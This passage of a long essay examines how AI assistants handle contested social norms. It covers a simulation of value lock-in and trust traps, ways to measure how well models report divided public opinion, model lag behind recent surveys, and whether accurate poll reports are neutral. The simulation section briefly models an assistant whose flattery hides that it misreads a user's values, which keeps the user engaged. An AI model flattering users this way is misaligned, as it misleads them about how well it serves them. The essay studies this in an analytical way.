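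Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, have turned value lock-in into a mathematical model. It follows 1,000 simulated people, each with a personal AI assistant, and uses three main quantities:

- V is the user's values, a list of 60 numbers, of which 40 concern the whole society and 20 the user's own group.
- M is the assistant's copy of those values.
- E is the set of values that best suits the conditions in which the user's group lives. It drifts slowly and sometimes jumps.

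At each step, the assistant revises its copy:

new M = M + λ(V − M)

With the default λ of 0.1, the copy closes a tenth of the gap at each step, so it lags behind a user whose values keep changing. The user's values change too:

new V = V + α(M − V) + s(N − V) + w(E − V) + a small random change

Here N is the average of the user's social contacts, s is the strength of their influence, w is how quickly the user learns from conditions, and α is how strongly the assistant draws the user towards its copy. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but acknowledge that the term isn't standard.

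When conditions drift at a steady speed, the user's values end up behind them by

speed of drift × (1/w) × (1 + α/λ)

With the default w of 0.05, a user whom the assistant doesn't influence stays 20 steps behind. The default α of 0.1 doubles this lag to 40 steps, and an α of 0.5 raises it to 120. Faster copying shortens the lag, to 24 steps when λ is raised to 0.5 at the default α. Tomašev and colleagues prove that, in steady drift, a larger α always increases the lag for a single user and assistant.

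The user may not notice the assistant falling behind, because the gap between the two depends only on the drift and λ. At the default settings, it stays at 10 steps however far both fall behind. People in the simulation rely on an assistant that resembles them, even if its values no longer suit their conditions, which Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap.

They also simulate a sudden jump in conditions, after which people under strong influence from their assistants (α = 0.5) stay far behind. They call these people trapped, which is a little strong. With the default settings and no social influence, the equations imply that about 37% of the gap would remain at α = 0.5 when the simulation ended, 120 steps after the jump, compared with 6% at α = 0.1. The gap would keep closing after that, because the assistant's copy eventually catches up with the user. So after a single jump, the assistant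 slows people's adjustment but doesn't change where they end up.

Social influence can change where groups settle. Suppose conditions favour a value of +1 for one group and −1 for another. At the default strengths of social influence and learning, the groups settle at about +0.33 and −0.33. With very strong social influence, both approach zero, which suits neither group.

An extension adds fixed values chosen by the developer. Suppose these values are zero, exactly midway between the two groups, and pull on the assistant's copy as strongly as the user does. Each group then settles at half its preferred value, even without social contact. A developer who favours neither group can therefore still weaken the norms of both.

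Other extensions add more feedback. If people's values also shape the conditions they live in, assistants that lag also slow changes in those conditions. If assistants learn from one another's output, they can become more alike even though their users never meet and remain different.

Much of this follows from the simulation's assumptions. The assistant can only draw people towards their own earlier values, so it necessarily slows them down when conditions keep changing. The simulation also defines E as the best set of values, so falling behind it counts as a loss. Tomašev and colleagues accept that this assumption fails if society moves in a harmful direction, such as eroding human rights, when attachment to older values could protect people. They also leave out generational replacement, which accounted for a substantial part of the change in American views on same-sex relationships.

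They propose that the assistant reduce its influence when a user's values are far from E. They acknowledge that a real assistant can't observe E and would need a substitute measure. In a dispute about the spare room, choosing that measure would mean deciding which family's values suit present conditions, which is what the families disagree about. The simulation explains well how delay could build up, but it contains no data from real users and can't show which norms an assistant should follow.

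### Updates that take no side

The critic's argument doesn't apply to some norm updates, because the relevant groups accept the change. The 1936 question about married women's work divided people then, but today both the strict and the relaxed parents would probably be pleased that their daughter has a job. A model that still treated her employment as improper would be out of date for both families. Developers need evidence about each group to identify such cases, since a national majority can hide a large group that hasn't changed its mind. Stanczak and colleagues use remote work as their example of a norm that has changed, and say that many industries now accept it. Some employers still consider it less productive, so this norm is only partly settled.

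A model can also learn about a change in law without taking a side. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) points out that a chatbot's suggestion to go out and meet friends was ordinary advice before the Covid-19 pandemic, but would have been against the law in most countries during it. Supporters and opponents of the lockdowns could agree on what the law required. An update is neutral if it teaches the model which restrictions apply, where, and when they end. It would take a side if it also taught the model that the restrictions were right.

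The same is true of correcting a description. A model that gives 46% as the share of Americans who find changing one's gender morally acceptable is using the 2021 figure. Replacing it with the 2026 figure of 38% need not change any verdict or default, and both sides can accept the correction even if one dislikes the trend. But the developer has to check that training on the new figure hasn't also shifted the model's advice.

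### Following each user's group

A developer could have the model follow the norms of each user's group instead of choosing one norm for everybody. Stanczak and colleagues give the example of a model that suggests a bar for the evening in a region that prohibits alcohol. Local knowledge would improve that answer. Ripa and Davies propose training separate LoRA add-ons for different moral perspectives and switching between them as needed. Following the norms of each user's group could satisfy neutrality of treatment, since the model would apply the same rule to everyone.

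Applying that rule can easily lead to stereotyping. A model that assumed every white evangelical Protestant opposed same-sex marriage would be wrong about more than a third of them. It would also have to find out or guess the user's religion, which many people would consider intrusive. Using more details about the person may improve the guess, but it is also more intrusive.

People also belong to several groups at once. The daughter may have strict parents, relaxed friends and colleagues who never discuss the subject. Tomašev and colleagues describe an extension of their simulation in which each person belongs to several subcultures to different degrees, and each subculture draws on a person's values in line with their degree of membership. This is more realistic than a single label, but a developer would still need a way to set the degrees. The developer couldn't tell from how much time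 the daughter spends with each group whose norm she wants to follow when she visits her parents.

Adaptation can also hold people to views they might otherwise outgrow. Tomašev and colleagues draw on the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences change people's values in ways they couldn't have foreseen. They also cite Richard Pettigrew's view that a rational choice should give weight to a person's past, present and expected future values. An assistant that learns only from past conversations gives no weight to the values its user may come to hold. A teenager from a strict congregation could keep receiving advice that fits the congregation's views while she is still deciding whether she shares them.

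Flattery makes this harder to notice. Tomašev and colleagues calculate the chance that someone keeps using an assistant as

e^(−γ(1 − f)d²)

where d is the gap between the user's values and the assistant's copy, γ is the user's sensitivity to that gap, and f is how far flattery hides it. With their default γ of 5 and a gap of 0.5, the chance is 29% without flattery and 78% if flattery hides four-fifths of the effect. These are illustrations rather than measurements, but they show how a user might stay with an assistant whose picture of them is wrong. Updating the picture faster would reduce the delay, though Tomašev and colleagues warn that rapid adjustment could make the system swing back and forth.

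Following the user's group also leaves shared decisions unresolved. If the mother asks for a sleeping plan, the model may suggest two rooms, and if the daughter asks about the same weekend, it may suggest one. The family still has to agree on a plan. Stanczak and colleagues raise a similar concern about specialised models, which may fit local norms better but risk fragmenting values.

A model can avoid much of the stereotyping by adapting to what users say rather than to the group they seem to belong to. A mother who writes that unmarried guests sleep apart in her house has stated the rule she wants, whatever her neighbours think. She can also change that instruction later without having to show that she has left her group.

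## How accurately can a model report the distribution of views?

A model can follow a mother's rule once she has stated it, but many users state no rule and ask whether an unmarried couple should share a room. The model could report how people divide on the question, but it would have to do so accurately. Its accuracy depends on how it produces the figures, whose views they describe and how much opinion has changed.

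### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, set out three things that a developer might want from a model when people disagree:

- Overton pluralism: the answer covers all the reasonable positions. A position counts as reasonable if there is some evidence for it but no proof, or if a substantial part of the population agrees with it. The name comes from the "Overton window", a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable.
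- Steerable pluralism: the model answers faithfully from a perspective that someone has specified.
- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as people in a reference population do.

An Overton-pluralist model asked about the spare room would explain the case for one room and the case for two. A steerable model told to answer as a strict Catholic parent would recommend two rooms, for that parent's reasons. A distributionally pluralist model would recommend sharing in about 60 conversations out of 100 if 60% of the reference population favoured it.

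That last behaviour is useful for simulating a survey but strange in an adviser, because each user gets one recommendation and never sees the split. A report gives the split in a single answer, for example that about 60% would let the couple share. Sorensen and colleagues suggest something similar for Overton pluralism, where positions listed side by side can look equally well supported when they aren't. A model could add how much support each position has, though they warned that models in 2024 struggled to do this. Training a model to cover more positions doesn't by itself teach it how common each one is. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, trains a single small model to present several perspectives, where an earlier system used several community-specific models.

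Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, survey 70 works available by mid-October 2026. They keep the three aims and add the question of whose views define success, which could be those of a whole population, a country or a subgroup. Only 29 works specified both an aim and a human reference clearly enough to classify. Five of those tested distributional pluralism for subgroups, the combination that matters most for contested norms.

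### Measuring the error

Wu and Bodhwani write the distributional target as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

Here x is a question, y is one of the possible answers and g is the reference population. P_H is the share of people in g who give that answer, and P_M is the model's estimate of that share. Surveys only estimate P_H, so the target has its own margin of error.

A common measure of the gap between the two is total variation distance:

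distance = ½ × the sum, over all answers, of |P_M − P_H|

The total variation distance is the share of responses that would have to change for the two distributions to match. Zero means a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. Suppose 60% of people favour one answer and 40% favour another, but the model reports 98% and 2%. Each figure is off by 0.38, so the distance is ½ × (0.38 + 0.38) = 0.38.

Total variation ignores the order of the answers, so it penalizes confusing "strongly agree" with "agree" as much as confusing it with "strongly disagree". Many studies therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how many steps along the scale the misplaced responses would have to move.

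Either measure can hide large errors if the reference population is too broad. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example in which a model swaps the views of two equal-sized groups.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who favour A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Model's figure for A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Total variation distance | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The model matches the overall distribution perfectly but is wrong by 0.6 about each group. On a familiar political question, a model is unlikely to reverse the groups' views completely, but it could easily understate the difference between them. Gallup found in 2026 that 87% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans thought the law should recognise same-sex marriages. If the parties were equally large and a model gave 62% for both, its combined figure would be right, but its figure for each party would be off by 25 points.

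### Three ways to get the figures

A language model assigns a probability to each word or word fragment (a token) that could come next. Researchers can read the probabilities it gives to a question's answer labels, such as A, B and C. They can also tell the model to answer as a member of some group, repeat this many times and count the answers. Or they can ask the model for the percentages directly.

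Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared token probabilities, strings of 30 simulated answers and stated percentages. In their first test, the prompt gave a biased coin's chance of heads and told the model to simulate a flip. The token probabilities were often far from that chance, while the percentages and the strings of 30 flips came much closer.

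The researchers then used survey questions about politics and values, and a new set of ratings of how likely people were to read particular books. The table shows GPT-4's average total variation distance from the answers of the groups it was describing.

| Method | Distance |
|---|---|
| Stated percentages | 0.229 |
| String of 30 simulated answers | 0.278 |
| Equal shares for every answer, without using a model | 0.363 |
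| Token probabilities | 0.550 |

GPT-4's token probabilities were less accurate than assuming that every answer was equally popular. Its stated percentages were much better, but they still assigned more than a fifth of responses to the wrong answers. On the American survey questions and the book ratings, GPT-4's distance from the actual distribution was 0.204, compared with 0.250 for crowd workers who did the same task. Meister and colleagues gave this lead little weight because people are poor judges of what their political opponents think.

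Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, tested repeated sampling on a larger scale. They took 84 political questions from a 2022 survey of about 60,000 Americans and divided the respondents into 20 groups by ideology, race and gender. For each question and group, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini answered 20 times as a member of the group and, separately, estimated the group's percentages once. The estimated percentages were closer to the survey results in 77.3% of the 1,680 cases. Repeated sampling did worse mainly because all 20 answers were often the same. It was occasionally more accurate when a real group was nearly unanimous, because the estimated percentages tended to exaggerate the group's divisions.

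Preference training is a likely reason stated percentages work better. Under the assumptions of the earlier 60/40 calculation, it raises the probability of the majority answer to about 98%. Sorensen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared several real models before and after such training. For Google's Gemma 7B, the Jensen–Shannon distance between its answers and Americans' survey answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52. Stating percentages avoids some of this distortion because the split is itself the answer, so a model that always gives its most probable reply can still reply "60%".

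The language of the prompt also affects accuracy. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, asked models for percentages in English and in the languages of ten countries. Using a country's own language brought the figures closer to that country's survey answers in over 82% of comparisons.

### What training on survey data adds

A developer can also train a model on the shares themselves. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, did this with 3,229 questions from Pew surveys, each paired with the answers of particular groups, such as people living in the American South. They adjusted four openly available models to minimise

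the sum, over all answers, of P_H × ln(P_H / P_M)

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again. Like the simplest training method described earlier, minimising it preserves a 60/40 split.

Suh and colleagues then tested the models on about 500 other Pew questions and on 133 from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. The training reduced the average Wasserstein distance by 32% to 46% compared with the best alternative methods. For the largest model, Llama 3 70B, the distance fell from 0.138 to 0.094 on the Pew questions and from 0.160 to 0.096 on the General Social Survey. Even random samples of the real respondents differed from the full results by about 0.03, so no method could be expected to reach zero. Excluding that 0.03, the training removed about two-fifths of the error on the Pew questions and half on the General Social Survey.

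The models also improved on groups absent from the training data. This makes it less likely that they had only memorised answers and suggests that surveys can teach a model something general about how opinions vary. But the surveys come from particular years, so a model trained on them can go out of date like any other.

### What an average hides

Some striking accuracy figures concern how well models predict average ratings. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, 555 Americans rated behaviour such as crying on a bus or reading in church from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). GPT-4.5's estimates of the average rating for each scenario were off by 0.68 points on average, a smaller average error than any participant's. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each came closer than at least 96% of participants.

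The comparison favours the models, because the researchers asked them to predict the average but asked people for their own ratings. A participant who knew the majority view and disagreed with it counted as inaccurate. The researchers reply that when people rate appropriateness, they are estimating a shared standard. That is plausible for belching at a job interview, but less so for a contested norm, where people may reject a standard they know others hold.

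When one model was wrong about a scenario, the others tended to be wrong in the same direction, so asking a second model is a weak check on the first. For example, people gave reading in church an average rating of 6.43, but GPT-4.5 predicted 2.73, and Claude and Gemini also underestimated it. The researchers suspect that people were thinking of hymns and scripture.

As in the contribution game described earlier, an accurate average can hide a dispute. The study's figures suggest that some scenarios divided people. The largest standard error was 0.53 and each scenario had about 40 ratings, which implies a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. Ratings spread evenly from 0 to 9 would have a standard deviation of 2.9, so the ratings for that scenario were probably bunched towards the two ends of the scale.

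Good predictions are also weak evidence of how a model will behave. The mathematician Olle Häggström makes this point about the study in a blog post, *LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025), distinguishing knowing a norm from being inclined to follow it.

The most common answer can be as misleading as the average. In *ChronoCulture*, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) assembled 10,360 pairs of survey results from 72 countries. Each pair gives one country's answers to the same question in an earlier and a later year. One pair comes from Bangladesh, where surveys asked whether army rule was a good or bad way to govern the country.

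| Answer | 1996 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0% | 13.1% |
| Fairly good | 5.8% | 25.9% |
| Fairly bad | 23.1% | 22.2% |
| Very bad | 70.1% | 38.9% |

"Very bad" was the most common answer in both years, so a test that scored only the top answer would record no change. Yet the share who thought army rule was good rose from about 7% to 39%, turning a nearly unanimous view into a contested one. The total variation distance between the two years is 0.32. In 68.2% of all the pairs in which opinion had shifted, the most common answer stayed the same. The opposite error is rarer, with a slight movement changing the top answer in 8.5% of the pairs in which opinion was stable.

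### How far behind are the models?

Three studies compare models with results from different years of the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about religion, family, politics and other subjects in waves since 1981.

Liu and colleagues found that, on 75 questions asked in all three of the latest waves, answers from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 matched the most recent wave best. They suggest this is because the people who rate answers during training hold present-day views and because recent text is more plentiful. The result is reassuring, but it covers only a small set of countries. The researchers chose countries that the models already represented well when judged against the latest wave, which may have biased the comparison towards that wave.

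Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, studied 40 countries and more recent models. They used each country's answers to ten questions to place it on a map with two axes. One axis runs from traditional values, such as religious faith and obedience, to secular ones. The other runs from concern with economic and physical security to "self-expression", which includes tolerance and political participation. They then asked each model for the percentages in each country and placed the model's answers on the same map.

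When the prompt named a country but no year, the models placed it fairly well. Their points were on average 0.15 to 0.24 units from its latest surveyed position, while a typical country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map. Averaged over the countries, the latest wave was again the best match, but it was the closest match for only 36% of individual countries with Claude Opus 4.8 and 42% with GPT-5.5, compared with about 57% for the other two models.

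The table shows the average number of years between the closest wave and the latest one. It also shows how much of the surveyed change each model reproduced in the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction.

| Model | Average years behind the latest survey | Median share of the change captured |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.0 | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.0 | 58% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.7 | 68% |
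| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.5 | 56% |

The lags may be somewhat overstated. A model's answers can't be matched to a wave later than the latest one, so random error in placing a country can only make the model look more out of date. But none of the surveys is more recent than 2023, so a model that matched the latest ones perfectly could still be several years behind current opinion. A simple delay also doesn't explain all of the errors. Most of the countries had moved towards self-expression, yet three of the four models placed countries too far in that direction.

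Daryani and colleagues also tested whether the models could identify when a country had changed, and only Gemini did better than chance in every version of the test. In the four countries where values had hardly moved, all the models' answers showed more change than the surveys did. In six other countries, values had reversed direction. The models had 24 chances to reproduce these reversals, and in four their answers turned sharply enough and by an adequate amount. They seem to have learned a general pattern in which societies become more secular and tolerant, but not much about when particular countries departed from it. If the same is true within the United States, a model could easily miss a reversal such as the fall in acceptance of changing one's gender since 2021.

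Saha and colleagues reached similar conclusions by examining questions individually. Their data cover 1985 to 2022 and come from the World Values Survey and another international programme. They asked six models to predict the percentages for the same question and country in two different years. To avoid mistaking poor knowledge of a country for a failure to track change, they first dropped the quarter of question-and-country combinations that each model predicted worst. Even so, in 80% to 87% of the pairs where opinion had shifted, both of a model's predictions were closer to one year's results than to the other's. For example, Canadian attitudes to abortion changed markedly between 1999 and 2022, but Llama 3.3 70B gave similar figures for both years.

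Neither study found that adding a date to the prompt improved accuracy much. In Daryani and colleagues' test, naming the year of the latest survey left accuracy almost unchanged. Saha and colleagues found that a date helped some predictions and harmed about as many. It did improve the average prediction when the prompt named an older year and opinion had since changed a great deal.

Accuracy also varied by subject. For large shifts, the models predicted the right direction in 82% to 94% of cases on family and life priorities, but in only about half on democracy and social inequality. The first result is mildly encouraging for a question like the spare room. Even when the models got the direction right, though, they usually underestimated how far opinion had moved.

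### Groups within a country

A national figure can be accurate and current but hide the division that makes a norm contested. Overall support for American anti-discrimination laws hardly changed between 2015 and 2026, while the gap between the parties more than doubled. A model that reported about 70% for everyone would therefore have done well on a national test throughout. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that their country-level data can hide differences between groups.

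Gong and colleagues provide some of the best recent evidence on groups. After they allowed for differences between questions, GPT-4o-mini's overall accuracy was about the same for men and women and for white and non-white people. Accuracy varied more with ideology. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's typical error in estimating a group's average answer was about 0.15. The error was 0.065 larger for very conservative people than for moderates, and 0.013 larger for very liberal people than for moderates. A user asking what conservatives think would therefore get a less reliable answer than one asking about liberals.

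The study covers one small model that was already dated when the paper appeared, and the groups are broad. It has no results for religion or age, both of which divide Americans sharply on sexual and family norms. But a statistical model given only the question's wording and the group could predict about half of the variation in the language model's accuracy on questions the statistical model hadn't seen. A developer could use these predictions to decide when a language model should give percentages and when it should say that it doesn't know.

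A model asked to speak as a member of a group may also caricature that group. When Meister and colleagues told models to answer as Democrats, the simulated Democrats said they were "very likely" to read a given book 25% of the time, compared with 12% for real Democrats. Showing the models real answers to similar questions greatly reduced the exaggeration.

Better models can't remove the limits of the surveys. In a simple random sample of 100 people, a result of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points. A national poll of 1,000 may include far fewer than 100 people from a small religious group, and fewer still in each of that group's age brackets. Wu and Bodhwani warn that results for narrower groups are informative only if enough people in them have answered.

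Whether models keep up with changes of opinion within groups is still an open question. Gong et al. used a single survey year, and Daryani et al. and Saha et al. treated each country as a whole, so none of these studies can show whether a model has learned that support for same-sex marriage has fallen among Republicans since 2022 but not among Democrats.

### Would a fresh poll solve the problem?

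A model with a search engine needn't rely on what it learned in training. When asked what share of Americans find sex between unmarried people morally acceptable, it can look up Gallup's May 2026 figure and report 65%. The coin experiment suggests this should work, since models given the right number in the prompt could restate it accurately as a percentage. If a good pollster has asked the question recently, retrieval is probably the best way to correct for the lag that Daryani and colleagues measured.

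It is less help when no poll has covered the question, as with the spare room. A model would then have to work from related polls, and many parents who accept premarital sex may still want separate rooms in their own house. The evidence on whether related polls help is mixed. Meister and colleagues gave models the real results for five similar questions, and the predictions improved for every model except GPT-3.5. Suh and colleagues tried something similar with Llama 3 70B, and the predictions got worse, with the average distance rising from 0.138 to 0.166. They also changed the format of the answer, which may account for the difference. Neither team tested a model that had to search for polls itself and judge which ones were relevant.

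The polls a model retrieves can also give different results. PRRI's and Gallup's 2025 figures for Republican support for same-sex marriage, for example, differ by eight points. A model that reported only one figure would quote the poll correctly but give the user too much confidence in it. Reporting both, with their dates and question wording, would be more accurate, though longer than many users want.

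Retrieval also wouldn't help the mother much if she wants to know what her neighbours expect, because ordinary polls don't record that. It wouldn't help much either if she asks only for a sleeping plan, because nothing in that request would prompt the model to search.

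## Is an accurate report of the distribution neutral?

Language models often misjudge how opinion divides, but suppose one correctly quotes a good recent poll. Strict and relaxed parents could both check the figures against that poll. The answer could still help one side, because somebody chose which figures to include and because figures can influence readers.

### Two accurate answers to one question

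In May 2026, 65% of Americans told Gallup that the law should recognise same-sex marriages. A user who asks a model what Americans think about this could get either of these answers:

- About two-thirds of Americans support same-sex marriage, up from 27% in 1996. Among adults under 35, support is 78%.
- American support for same-sex marriage has fallen to 65%, from 71% in 2023. Among Republicans, it has fallen to 37%, from 55% in 2022.

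All the figures come from the same pollster and the same question. Someone who saw only the first answer might think the dispute was nearly over, while someone who saw only the second might think the country was changing its mind. The table shows how five choices can help either side.

| Choice | Figure that helps supporters | Figure that helps opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 85% support in Massachusetts | 47% support in Mississippi |
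| Question wording | 49% of Republicans in favour in 2025 (PRRI) | 41% of Republicans in favour in 2025 (Gallup) |
| Answer options | 60% of voters wanted some legal recognition in 2004 | 72% of voters did not choose marriage in 2004 |
| Starting date | Up from 27% in 1996 | Down from 71% in 2023 |
| Breakdown by group | 78% of adults under 35 | 37% of Republicans |

In the national exit poll at the 2004 presidential election, 25% of respondents chose marriage for same-sex couples, 35% chose civil unions and 37% chose no legal recognition. Anyone reporting the result could add the civil-union group to either of the others and get a majority.

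A sixth choice is the order in which an answer presents the positions. Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick found that in Ohio's 1992 elections, candidates often did better where their names came first on the ballot, by about 2.5 percentage points on average. This effect may not carry over to a paragraph about opinion, but a hurried reader may well remember the first figure best.

A developer can limit selective reporting by fixing a format in advance. The model might always give the latest national figure, the figures for each party and the change over ten years. That would satisfy neutrality of treatment, since every topic would get the same format. But the format would still affect the reader's impression. Gallup's figure for same-sex marriage was 61% in 2016, 70% in 2021 and 65% in 2026, which is a rise of four points over ten years but a fall of five points over the last five. A fixed period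 would probably help different sides on different topics, which is better than letting the model choose a period each time.

A report of the distribution can be accurate without being neutral. Researchers often compare a model's opinions with the distribution of public opinion, but Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that nobody argues this distribution is itself neutral.

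### How readers respond to a majority

People sometimes move towards a view because they learn it is popular, which political scientists call a bandwagon effect. In *Are Public Opinion Polls Self-Fulfilling Prophecies?* (2014), David Rothschild and Neil Malhotra gave Americans randomly varied figures for public support of three policies. The figures affected people's own support, although the size of the effect depended on the policy.

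Evidence from real elections supports the same conclusion. Until a reform changed the timing, some French overseas territories voted after exit polls from the mainland had revealed the winner. In *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (2015), Rebecca Morton and colleagues used the reform to estimate that knowing the result lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points and made those who did vote more likely to choose the winner. Part of this effect may be specific to elections, because a voter who knows the result has less reason to vote, whereas a family that knows what most others do about bedrooms still has to make its own decision.

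Information about other people can also change private behaviour. For *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (2007), Schultz, Nolan and colleagues read the electricity meters of 290 Californian households and left notes on their doors giving each household's consumption and the neighbourhood average. Households that had used more than average cut their consumption by 1.22 kilowatt-hours a day, but those that had used less increased theirs by 0.89. When the researchers also drew a smiling face on the notes to low users, the increase nearly disappeared.

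An accurate average was enough to make low users of electricity consume more, even though nobody had told them to. People may respond differently to a contested norm, because they usually care more about sexual morality than about matching their neighbours' electricity use. A report of a split also gives more information than an average. In the contribution game described earlier, people who saw a polarized community relied more on their own values. A model that reports the whole distribution may therefore put less pressure on people than one that reports an average or says only what "most people" think.

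The wording of a trend might matter too. *Dynamic Norms Promote Sustainable Behavior, Even if It Is Counternormative* (Sparkman and Walton, 2017) compared statements about how many people are eating less meat now with statements about how that number is changing. *Why should I when no one else does?*, a review of such appeals, gives an example in which one version said that 30% of people make an effort to eat less meat, and the other said that 30% had started to do so in the last five years. Readers of the second version were more interested in cutting down. In a similar test on people queuing at a campus café, described by Stanford News (2017), 34% of those who read that some people "are starting to limit" their meat ordered a meatless lunch, compared with 17% of those who read that some people "limit" it.

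Later studies give less reason to think that this result is general, or that the choice between "65%" and "65%, down from 71%" matters a great deal. When Sparkman and Walton added a control group that read neither message, neither version differed from it significantly. Aldoh, Sparks and Harris (2024), in *Shifting norms, static behaviour*, tested 1,294 British people and found no advantage for the trend wording, either immediately or a week later, though adding a visual cue to the trend message helped at first. *Burdens of proof for dynamic norms interventions*, a blog review updated in 2026, cites a meta-analysis that found a very small effect on preference for vegetarian meals, 0.07 standard deviations.

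Some of the weak results may have occurred because people didn't notice the message. The same review describes interviews with 155 customers at workplace cafeterias that had displayed trend messages for eight weeks. Only 67 remembered the materials, and three of them recalled the message correctly. A person who asks a chatbot for a figure is more likely to read it. But participants in Aldoh and colleagues' study read the message as part of a survey, so inattention probably doesn't explain every null result.

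### When a report changes the norm it describes

A social norm depends partly on what people think others expect of them, so poll figures can change it without changing anyone's morals. According to a review by Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*, the ways people form these beliefs include hearing such figures, watching others and seeing what institutions do.

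Tankard and Paluck studied an institutional decision, the Supreme Court's June 2015 ruling in favour of same-sex marriage. For *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (2017), they surveyed 1,063 people in five waves. After the ruling, people thought other Americans were more supportive of same-sex marriage, but their own attitudes did not change. Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?* reports the same pattern among both liberals and conservatives.

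ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms* also describes an experiment that the researchers ran with more than 1,600 people before the ruling. Some read an article saying that the Court would probably rule in favour of gay marriage, and others read that it would probably rule against it. Those who expected a favourable ruling thought that public support was higher, and in this case their own attitudes became more favourable too. There is therefore more consistent evidence that such signals change what people expect of others than that they change personal views.

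People don't simply infer public opinion from court rulings. In *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, Clark, Paluck and colleagues studied the 2022 decision that ended the constitutional right to abortion. After the ruling, Americans thought public support for abortion was higher than they had before. The researchers suggest that heavy news coverage of opposition to the ruling may explain this. If so, reports of what the public thought affected people's estimates more than the ruling itself did.

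The clearest evidence that opinion figures can affect behaviour comes from Saudi Arabia. For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott gathered 500 young married men in Riyadh, in groups of about 30 from the same area. In private, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three-quarters underestimated how many others in the room agreed. The researchers told a random half the true figure. Each man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service.

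Of the men who had learned the true figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the rest. Three to five months later, 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other men's wives. The difference in how many wives were working was much smaller and not statistically significant. Most of the men had already supported women working outside the home, so the figure mainly changed what they thought other men believed.

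The same thing could happen on the parents' street if 80 of the 100 couples insist on two rooms only because they fear shocking the neighbours. If a model tells those 80 that only 20 couples disapprove of sharing, and they believe it, they lose their reason for insisting. The norm could collapse without anybody changing their moral view. If the couples had instead underestimated how many neighbours disapproved, a correct figure could have strengthened the norm.

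Whether the model has acted neutrally depends on the baseline. Reporting the figure helps the relaxed families compared with what the neighbours would have done if nobody had told them anything, while withholding it helps the strict families compared with what the neighbours would do if they knew one another's opinions. This is a practical example of Raz's objection to neutrality of effect. There is a good case for preferring the informed baseline, since few people would defend a norm on the grounds that it survives only through a mistake. But a strict parent could reply that habits can be valuable even when the people who keep them have forgotten the reasons for them.

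There seem to be no experiments from 2025 or 2026 that measure what people think, expect or do after a chatbot tells them how opinion is divided. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reports a related experiment, in which people joined a conversation where one AI agent argued for a change of attitude and another responded. People changed their own attitudes more when the second agent accepted the argument than when it resisted, especially after an icebreaker session. This is only indirect evidence about the effects of reporting how opinion is divided, because the experiment involved one artificial companion rather than a population.

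Jonathan Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, argues that a model trained to leave users' views unchanged would be worse than a persuasive one. It would have to hide facts, argue against the user or lie whenever the truth might change somebody's mind. In the Saudi case, it would have had to conceal the 87% figure from the men whose behaviour the figure might affect.

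### Does a share answer a moral question?

One objection to reporting what share of people hold each view is that popularity does not make a view right. In 1958, 4% of Americans approved of interracial marriage. A mixed couple could have used that figure to predict how others might treat them, but not to determine whether marrying was wrong.

A report of majority opinion can be taken as advice, even though it only describes opinion and the user is free to disagree. People usually assume that a reply is relevant to their question, as the philosopher Paul Grice observed in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). If the mother asks whether it is wrong to let the couple share and is told that 65% of Americans accept premarital sex, she may reasonably take this as a hint that sharing is fine. Fisher and colleagues give a similar example about school budgets. A model that gives the current share, 30%,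 instead of recommending how much of a budget should go to schools may appear to endorse 30%. A sentence explaining that the figure doesn't settle the question would help, although nobody seems to have tested how much.

Another objection concerns minorities. If a transgender teenager asks a model whether there is something wrong with her, Gallup's finding that 57% of Americans call changing one's gender morally wrong would be accurate, but giving it as the answer would make her standing appear to depend on the majority's approval. The Supreme Court made a related point in 1943, when it ruled that schools could not force children to salute the flag and wrote that fundamental rights "may not be submitted to vote". The children in that case were Jehovah's Witnesses, so the concern applies to unpopular religious groups as much as to sexual minorities. Strict parents may also feel that a poll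 reduces a religious duty to a preference that fewer and fewer people share.

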